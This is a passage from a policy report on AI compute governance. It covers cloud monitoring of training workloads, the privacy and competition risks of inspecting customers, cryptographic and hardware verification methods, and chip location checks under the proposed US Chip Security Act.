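| Catches 98.9%, wrongly flags 3.06%, as in the telemetry study | 10,000 | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%, after the provider excludes small jobs | 100 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 92% |

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high because reporting an innocent customer could have serious consequences. Their main solution is to ignore small jobs. In the last row of the table, the provider has used its billing records to exclude the 9,900 workloads that used too few chips to be frontier training. With only 100 workloads left to check, the same classifier produces about one false flag instead of 100. The classifier in the telemetry study would need this step because it is meant to detect training of any size, and would otherwise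 also flag students and small firms training small models.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because the large jobs that remain are often the ones most like training. The telemetry study compared 286 ways of running non-training work on one type of chip with training, and about 35% had a ratio of calculation to memory use within the training range. The full classifier also uses many other clues, but an error rate that is 1% across all workloads could easily be higher among the largest.

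A customer who is wrongly flagged may have to answer questions about its work. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which customers declare what they plan to do, a classifier checks the declaration, and the provider investigates doubtful cases. A drug company that rented 5,000 chips to simulate how molecules bind to a protein might have to say so, and perhaps offer evidence. Its answer could reveal something about the drug even if its telemetry revealed nothing.

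If cloud providers report every flagged workload to the regulator without investigating, the government collects information about customers who are mostly innocent. If providers investigate first and report only when they have good reason to suspect a violation, as Heim and colleagues suggest, the government learns less about customers and the provider learns more. Customers who compete with their cloud provider may prefer to give this information to the government.

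### Inspecting code and data

Some rules require information about what a workload contains. Executive Order 14110, for example, had a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A regulator might also want to confirm that a developer had run a required safety test. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently check such things without seeing the customer's code or data, and they consider that much access unacceptable. They hope that confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's owner during processing, will eventually let customers prove specific facts without giving providers that access.

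Inspection would expose the secrets that an observer could only infer from the other methods. Code reveals the model's design and training method. Data may include personal records, or text that the developer has licensed at great expense. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without spending millions of dollars to train one.

Inspecting customers' work would also break promises that cloud providers have made to them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares the terms of the three largest providers. Amazon says it will not access customer content without consent unless the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors for governments. Google's terms are less explicit, but it encrypts stored content automatically. Customers of all three can also use confidential computing. A provider that had to inspect their work might need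 to redesign the product it had sold them.

Lu argues that compulsory inspection could also violate the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting for their own reasons. Several appeals courts have ruled that companies looking for child abuse images were acting privately, because the law required them to report images they found but not to search for them. A law that ordered cloud providers to search customers' training data could make them agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to those searches.

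Two federal appeals courts have ruled that officials need a warrant to open files that software has flagged but no employee has looked at, while two others have allowed officials to open such files without one. Under the stricter view, an official could not look at a customer's data without a warrant just because a classifier had flagged it.

Lu also claims that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. This argument is weaker, because courts protect code that expresses ideas more readily than code that only performs a task. In the best-known dispute, the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock a gunman's iPhone in 2016, but the case ended without a ruling after the FBI got into the phone another way.

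Lu expects reporting requirements for chip counts and running times to survive both kinds of challenge, since providers already have this information. But she concedes that limiting regulators to it could make the policy less useful. Compute is easy to measure, but regulators can learn little from it about what a model can do.

Inspection raises personal privacy concerns when it extends to deployed models. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that current compute thresholds do not count inference, although developers increasingly improve results by giving a model more computing time to answer. Monitoring individual queries would affect users much more directly than monitoring a training run. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and few of them know which cloud company runs the model.

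### Cloud providers that compete with their customers

The best evidence of what cloud companies can learn about AI developers comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. In January 2024, the Commission ordered five companies to provide documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Publicly reported investments in these partnerships totaled more than $24 billion. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models and products.

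The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies varying degrees of access to information that other firms did not have, including details of the developers' models and methods, their finances, their future infrastructure needs, and their customers' usage and the revenue from it. Some agreements may also allow the partners to place engineers in each other's businesses. The staff warned that cloud companies might be able to use such information to build products that compete with their partners'.

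They did not report that any company had done so. They describe the report as neither a formal legal nor a formal economic analysis, take no position on whether anyone broke the law, and rely on documents submitted up to September 2024. Two of the five commissioners partly concurred and partly dissented when the Commission voted to release the report.

It also describes information that developers had agreed to share in return for money and computing power. Under a monitoring rule, Microsoft would learn little about OpenAI that it could not already find out. The rule would matter more to a developer that rents chips from Microsoft, Amazon or Google without taking their investment. The provider would have a legal duty to study that customer's largest workloads, and a reason to ask what they were for.

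Heim and colleagues expect oversight by cloud providers to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only the few customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But those customers are the ones most likely to compete with the provider's own AI laboratory, so a narrow rule does not remove the conflict of interest.

The usual remedy is an information barrier, a set of rules and access controls that separates staff who handle customers' information from staff who could exploit it. Banks use them to keep merger advisers apart from traders. A cloud provider could let a small compliance team see the telemetry and deny access to everyone in its AI laboratory. Providers already have some of the necessary controls. Heim and colleagues describe internal audits that record who opened customer data, when, and whether they had permission. Such records make casual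 snooping risky and give an injured customer evidence to use in court.

An information barrier does less to contain what people already know. An engineer who moves from the compliance team to the AI laboratory still knows what a rival's training run looked like. Senior executives may oversee both businesses, and they decide how many chips each gets. A barrier also does not restrict information that the contract allows the provider to use. Outsiders would find a violation hard to prove, because a company that launches a similar product six months later can claim it had the idea independently.

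Amazon's online shop offers a precedent. In 2020, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using private data about independent sellers to help its own retail business compete with them. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a legally binding promise not to use such data this way, with an independent trustee to check that it complied. A similar outside check would make a cloud provider's barrier against misusing customer data more believable than its own assurances would.

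Barriers cannot stop a provider from shielding a developer it is close to. A provider that owns part of a developer profits from the developer's success, so it may prefer not to report the developer. Heim and colleagues would add outside inspections and whistleblower protections in these cases, and would consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

### Government files

In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting information directly from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a model and, for a cluster, 10²⁰ operations a second with very fast connections. Companies above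 either threshold would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered further questions from BIS.

Plans are more sensitive than records of finished work because a rival still has time to react to them. The BIS proposal lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the agency appears never to have issued a final version.

The reports would have had some legal protection. BIS planned to add them to its rules on industrial surveys, which rest on the Defense Production Act. The Act forbids officials to publish information that a company has asked to keep confidential, unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. These penalties might deter a careless official, but they are very small compared with the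 value of a frontier developer's plans.

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute and time they used in training, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must have effective cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The protection for trade secrets has exceptions, such as for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

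Neither law can prevent the theft of records. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished financial results. The Commission later alleged that traders used them to make more than $4 million. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. They got in through Microsoft's cloud email service, so leaving records with a large cloud provider would not necessarily keep them safer.

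Confidentiality duties also do little to reassure customers who fear the government itself. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They also cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A foreign developer might reasonably wonder whether information it gave for AI safety would stay with the AI regulator.

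The EU's duty to delete may be the most useful of these protections, because nobody can steal or misuse a deleted file. Regulators would also lose little by deleting business plans. A six-month forecast loses most of its commercial value once the six months are over, and by then the regulator can compare it with what the company did and keep only the result.

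## Can compliance be checked without revealing data, code or models?

Researchers have looked for ways to let a developer prove that it followed a rule without handing over its data, code or model weights, because a regulator cannot leak files it never received. The techniques in the table limit what the inspector receives, in some cases to a single "pass" or "fail".

| Technique | What the inspector receives | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust |
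|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks of training records | Fingerprints of the whole record and a verdict on a few segments | Data, code and weights, if the check happens in a sealed place | The place where the check happens |
| Neutral cluster | A verdict from computers that neither side controls alone | Everything else the developer brings to the cluster | The cluster's hardware and guards |
| Confidential computing with attestation | A chip's signed statement that an agreed program ran, and the program's result | Everything the program does not output | The chip maker |
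| Zero-knowledge proof | A short mathematical proof about a model | Weights and intermediate calculations | The mathematics and the software that applies it |

### Fingerprints and spot checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could check a training run after it has finished. The method relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, but it does not reveal what the file contains.

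1. At random moments, each AI chip's built-in software saves the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run: the training data in order, the settings, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. It gives the inspector hashes of this record but not the record itself.
3. The inspector picks some chips at random, reads their hashes and asks the developer which training run each one came from.
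4. The inspector picks segments of that run's record at random. A cluster that both sides trust repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's.
5. If the segments match, the cluster checks the record against the rule, for example by adding up the compute.

The number of segments an inspector must check depends on the share of the record that is false, not on the record's length. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 5% of the segments are false and the inspector checks 60, that chance is about 95%.

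If a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every 13 minutes, the record has about 10,000 segments, and 60 of them make up 0.6% of it. Repeating those 60 takes as much computing as 13 hours of the original run, which a cluster of 500 H100s could do in about 11 days. Storage is the larger problem. Shavit says each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so the whole record could fill ten petabytes or more. Saving a checkpoint every two hours or so would cut the storage to a tenth, but 60 segments would then be 6% of the record.

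Small lies are much harder to find. If only 0.1% of the record is false, 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that an inspector would need 3,200 checks to raise that chance to 96%. An error of 0.1% hardly matters for a rule about total compute, but a dangerous set of biological data could easily be that small a share of the training data.

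The 0.6% also understates what the developer puts at risk. Every segment starts from a complete checkpoint, and one from late in the run is almost the finished model, so a developer could not safely give an inspector even one segment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces this exposure by dividing the record by layer as well as by time. The checker loads a few layers into secure hardware, confirms that they match the recorded hashes, and repeats a few training steps for those layers alone.

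Under Shavit's proposal, developers would have to keep records of every training run, including small ones, on any chip that the inspector might pick, because a hash of part of a model does not show how large the run was. He suggests exempting some chips for teaching and small-scale research.

No one has yet solved the problem of forgery. Researchers have shown that invented records can fool earlier versions of the re-running test, and Shavit leaves the design of a reliable test to future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists this as an open problem. Shavit has not measured the running cost either. He says only that developers would accept an extra 1% on their training bill much more readily than 20%.

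### Re-running work on neutral ground

A neutral cluster is a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer brings in its record, the cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes submitted earlier, and the inspector learns only whether the checks succeeded. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would use the results to account for a data centre's chip-hours. Once verified jobs account for most of those hours, the operator can argue that too few remain for a forbidden training run.

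Re-running is intrusive even if no person views the files, because the developer must move its most valuable files into a building it does not fully control and trust that no copy leaves. The cluster also needs hardware similar to the developer's, which Shavit expects to be hard to maintain. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as future work, so the cost figures are calculations like the one above, not measurements. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a mutually verified data centre is possible within a few years, given serious effort.

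Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to collect evidence without trusting the developer's chips. They would put devices on all the cables between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that passes through. The inspector would receive the hashes and could later demand the original data behind a random sample of them. That data would go to a separate secure cluster. Optical splitters would give both sides the same signal, so each could check that the other's equipment was working correctly. The team has designed the device but not built it, and expects a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

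The design protects the developer's secrets better than its users' privacy. Because the inspector can ask for any message, the developer must store all traffic, including people's conversations with its chatbot, for as long as the agreement requires. EU law imposes the opposite duty, to delete data, and the archive would be a more attractive target for thieves than anything in the regulator's files.

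### Confidential computing and its price

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts data in memory with keys that the machine's owner does not have. When a program starts, the hardware hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any data.

Baker and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other could use this for a safety test. The developer supplies an encrypted model, and the regulator supplies encrypted test questions. Both read the program that will run the test beforehand. The hardware runs the program and releases the agreed result, signed to show that this program produced it. The regulator never sees the model, and the developer cannot train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions.

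Confidential computing slows training somewhat. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight B200 chips. Each training step took 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion parameters and 13% longer for one with 41 billion. The slowdown for the 41-billion-parameter model rose to 24% with FP8, a less precise number format that developers choose for its speed. Nearly all the delay came from encrypting traffic between chips, since the calculations themselves ran at almost full speed.

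Inference can lose less speed when protected. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3% of its throughput on eight chips and 1.5% on four after the researchers tuned the software. With standard software, an 8-billion-parameter model on a single chip lost 34% to 39%. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also found large losses with standard software, about 10% on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, but they publish unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

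Using eight chips is an advance, because as recently as April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the technology as limited to one AI chip at a time. But frontier training links thousands of servers, and Nvidia's protected mode blocks the direct connections that normally carry data between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of losing these connections, which could well be larger than 13%. Even at 13%, a start-up with an $11.5 million training bill would pay about $1.5 million more.

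### When privacy blocks monitoring

Chip makers developed confidential computing to protect customers from their cloud provider. It protects them just as well from a provider looking for violations on a government's behalf. On Nvidia's chips, the protected mode switches off the tools that record which operations a chip performs, because they could leak the customer's data. This leaves the provider with little more than billing records and outside measurements such as power draw.

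A government could ban large customers from using confidential computing, but this would expose the data of the hospitals and banks that need it most. Or it could let customers keep the protection if their chips supply evidence of what the chips are running. Attestation can provide this evidence, but only for the jobs a customer chooses to attest, so a developer could attest its permitted work and run a forbidden job without attesting it.

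To close that gap, Baker and colleagues suggest making the chip start only with approved software that cannot run a job without signing a certificate for it. Customers could keep their work private from the cloud provider, but they could no longer run anything unrecorded. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the certificates contain and who can read them.

### Reporting only a few facts

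*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate security processor next to each AI chip to monitor its work and issue signed receipts. Companies could use these receipts to prove claims about their computing without describing individual jobs. A company that runs weather simulations could combine a month of receipts into one statement that its chips did no AI work. An AI developer could show that none of its training runs had crossed a compute threshold, and that its receipts accounted for the full capacity of its data centres.

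How much a compliance check reveals depends on how the permitted facts are worded. A receipt that gives the exact compute used to train a model reveals a figure that leading developers hide from their rivals. A receipt with only "below 10²⁶ FLOP" on it is enough to show compliance and reveals much less. But an inspector who could choose a new threshold for each yes-or-no question could halve the possible range each time, and after 20 questions would know the figure to within a millionth of the original range. The rule should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them. For safety tests, Baker and colleagues similarly say the developer should confirm that the test program outputs very little and cannot read individual weights.

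In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of such a processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still gave the idea its second-lowest readiness rating, "requires R&D". One open question is how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the security processor. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and little prevents the chip's owner from falsifying them.

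### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is a statement signed with a chip's key, and it is only as trustworthy as that key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, so a government that distrusts American companies has little reason to believe an attestation from an American chip. It would also have to trust more than one company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that Nvidia's protection depends on the security of the Intel or AMD processor in the same server, and lists published flaws in both.

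Secure hardware also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker could use software alone to extract the secret from which an early generation of AMD's protected server processors derives its signing keys. A cheat could use that secret to sign false statements that look genuine.

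Such flaws matter more in regulation than in ordinary business. A cloud customer mainly fears a dishonest provider or a rogue employee, but a regulator may have to rely on chips in the suspect's own building, where the suspect has months to take them apart. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the hardware itself usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that correcting them could mean replacing millions of expensive processors.

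Shavit proposes making tampering detectable rather than impossible. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that an inspector could find later, so random inspections would deter many of them. He estimates that catching any unreported training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 230 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Inspections would not catch attacks that leave no mark, such as the theft of AMD's secret by software.

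### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true, and it does not require trusting the chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to a specific set of model weights. The developer then turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Random challenges make a false proof almost certain to fail. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

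Checking a proof takes little time. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof for a whole training job in under 0.2 seconds. Producing proofs takes much more computation, as shown by the results collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). In the table, fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, here by adjusting a small add-on.

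| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce it | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
| Main calculations in a test on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
| The same test on a larger model | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
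| Each token of a model's answer | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | One Nvidia H100 |

The fine-tuning proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the steps they cover. If the same ratio applied to a 90-day training run, the proof would take almost 250 years on the same chips.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that burden by proving a property of the finished model instead of its training. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or refuses harmful requests. The developer then publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test material only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. Finally, the developer runs the test and proves that the reported score came from the fingerprinted model. The test results in the table come from this paper.

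The method suits a rule that requires a safety score, but it cannot show how much compute the training used or whether the data included anything forbidden. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and operations), which many leading developers keep secret. The proof applies only to the model with that fingerprint, so a regulator would still need evidence that the developer was serving the same model to the public.

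The figure in the last row of the table, from the company Attestable, works out at 53 tokens a second. That is about 20 times faster per token than the 13-billion-parameter result, although on a newer chip. Xia and colleagues caution that the systems in their review use different levels of security, so the times are not directly comparable. In September 2026, Ansari judged proofs for frontier models to be orders of magnitude too slow for commercial use and found that none of the four vendors he studied offered them. If Attestable's speed holds at full security, his judgement is already out of date for medium-sized models.

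Weaker proofs are faster but reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes 388 seconds, with a method that takes a few milliseconds to fingerprint the calculation and reveal a random sample of it. The sample contains values from inside the model and can include some of its weights. A developer might show these to a customer who already has the model but would hesitate to show them to a stranger.

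### Which firms a required technique would favour

A law that required a particular technique would help the companies that own it. If a regulator accepted only Nvidia's attestations, customers with other chips would have to switch or give up regulated work. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced their own versions of confidential computing, so Nvidia does have competition. Owners of older chips without the feature would have to replace working hardware.

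Engineering skill may matter as much as ownership. A provider that can tune its software loses about 3% of its output to confidential computing, while one that uses standard software may lose 35%. The second provider would need about 50% more chips to serve the same customers. This gap should shrink as the improvements that Asad and Grunseid tested reach standard software, so a rule that took effect early would harm small providers most.

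A regulator could limit the advantage by specifying what a company must prove without prescribing the method. Open designs would also help, because rivals can copy them and suspicious governments can examine them. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra, for the part of a chip that stores its keys and checks its software.

### What works today

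Confidential tests of a finished model are the closest to practical use. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, have run a pilot in which both sides could inspect the code before it ran, according to Lawfare. A willing company could do the same now with commercial chips. Developers could also start publishing hashes of their training records, which would take little effort and let an inspector check old runs once the tests improve.

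Other techniques need more research, particularly if the developer may be trying to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proofs of training, and attestation strong enough for regulators, as "requires R&D". Nobody has published a test of confidential computing at the scale of a frontier training run. Lucid Computing, a verification company, is building a test site in a government-funded research institute. An independent team will try to defeat the technology there, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance.

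The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It says inspectors can verify things such as the amount of compute, the origin of training data and compliance with safety tests, either today or soon. That is believable for a developer that keeps honest records, but Scher and Thiergart's assessment is more convincing for a determined government with its own chips. They judge that most methods need years of work, and that until then inspectors would need more physical access to data centres to make up for the missing technology. Regulators who act before privacy-preserving methods are ready would therefore have to ask developers to reveal more.

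## What do chips that report their location reveal, and to whom?

Officials need less information to enforce an export ban than to check a training run. They mainly want to know whether a chip is still in a country where its exporter could legally send it, and often it isn't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can visit and count the chips, or a distant computer can send each chip a message and time the reply.

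### Timing a reply

A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and returns the signature. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signature in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal had to travel both ways. The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

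The 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. Radio waves and lasers travel through air or space at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and a determined smuggler might build a radio or laser link. A cautious inspector would use the higher speed and conclude only that the chip was within 1,500 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both less than 1,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply doesn't show which country the chip is in. But the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. Even the cautious limit rules out both, so the reply is enough for an export official who wants to know whether the chip is in China.

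Timing is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. Every extra millisecond of delay, whether from signing the reply or from a busy router, adds 100 km to the possible distance. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, as researchers did with an early generation of AMD's protected processors. A small computer near the server could then use the key to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

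Sending the messages costs almost nothing. If a million chips each exchanged one kilobyte with a server every hour, one ordinary server could handle the resulting 24 gigabytes a day. The larger expenses are writing secure software for the chips, running trusted servers in many countries and investigating chips that do not reply.

### A map of data centres

A chip's reply to a location check shows that the chip is switched on, connected to a network and within a certain distance of the server. The reply would look the same whether the chip was training a frontier model, forecasting the weather or sitting idle, and it doesn't identify the user. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a company in Beijing was renting it over the internet, so location checks cannot replace rules on remote access.

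Replies from a whole fleet reveal much more. Whoever holds them can count a company's chips at each site and see when a new data centre opens and how fast it fills up. A rival could use the records to infer a provider's expansion plans, and a hostile army could use them to choose targets. The risk to individuals is small by comparison, because the location of a server in a data centre does not reveal a person's movements the way a phone's location does.

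Whoever runs the timing servers learns the most. If the chip maker runs them, it learns where its customers keep their machines, but it could delete the timings after each check and tell BIS only whether each chip passed. BIS would still hear about suspicious chips without learning where the others are.

Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate where its chips are. It announced the software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, and told Reuters that the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers would give a rough location. A year later, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

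Fleet Intelligence also measures performance, which can reveal far more about a customer's business than location can. How much privacy the neoclouds lose therefore depends on whether Nvidia keeps the performance data out of the audits and on how Nvidia itself uses that data. The requirement also burdens foreign neoclouds but not their American competitors.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that the bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, with supporters from both parties. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips.

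Lawmakers soon offered companies alternatives to location signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July, listed audits and company statements alongside them. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version with the same options, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. The Commerce Department would decide which method applied to whom.

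| Method | How it works | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspectors visit the site and check the chips | The number of chips, and whatever else the inspectors see in the building | An owner with advance notice can hide evidence |
| Company statement | A company confirms that it can account for all its chips | Little beyond that assurance | Officials have to trust the company |
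| Location signal | A trusted server times each chip's reply | The approximate location of every connected chip | A silent chip may be stolen, broken or simply offline |

An audit may expose more than a location signal, since it brings strangers into the building. Statements expose the least. The July 2025 draft accepted them only from companies with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version offered as an addition to the House defence bill, also accepts them from other companies that Commerce considers reliable. A foreign cloud provider without that approval would have to accept an audit, a location signal or some other method that satisfied Commerce.

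Audits could also be easy to evade. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners might have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Commerce could address it by choosing the dates at random, since "periodic" inspections need not be announced.

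Each version of the bill has demanded less of industry. The March 2026 text gave Commerce a year to introduce the first checks, twice as long as in the original, and told it to make companies report any chip that failed a check. Under Huizenga's June amendment, the final rule "may include" this reporting requirement, and Commerce has to require checks only as far as its own recommendations to Congress support them. Stronger mechanisms could follow, but Rehman calculates that they might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act's passage.

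The Act is now part of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Act among three chip bills in the package. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the package that week and that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The negotiators may have changed the details of the June amendment, since a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that one of the other two chip bills had been softened.

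### Can chip makers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

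Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone is not enough to show that location checks are feasible. But Nvidia has since required foreign neoclouds to use a location tool, which suggests that they are. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also notes that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. A company that could not make location signals work might still satisfy the law with audits or statements.

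The association's claim is easier to defend if it means that nobody has shown the checks can defeat smugglers. A demonstration with a cooperative owner proves that a chip can respond to a check, but leaves open whether an owner with months to attack the chip could forge the response. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether its tool could prevent smuggling.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, which would stop its replies without revealing where it had gone. If a million chips had to reply each month and 0.1% failed to, officials would have 1,000 cases a month to investigate, many involving chips that had broken down or lost their connection. To account for such faults, Huizenga's amendment allows companies a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they report a failure.

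Some companies support the bill because they expect to profit from it. In June 2026 three technology firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would increase chip sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report, the firms acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit because they develop location-tracking technology. GeoComply had already argued in *The Chip Security Act* (2026) that existing location technology could help enforce export controls.

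The letter's claim about faster approvals is plausible because the amendment directs Commerce to consider looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms. The Semiconductor Industry Association, however, expects sales to suffer. It warns in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that hasty legislation on costly and unproven features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

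### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a slower AI chip that the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, but published no evidence that the H20 contained any such feature.

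Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass a system's normal security. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would help hackers and hostile governments. He did not object to features such as "find my phone", because they are optional software that the user controls.

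By that standard, a location check that the customer chooses to install is acceptable. Nvidia's newer policy meets the standard less well, since a neocloud that has to install Fleet Intelligence has not freely chosen it.

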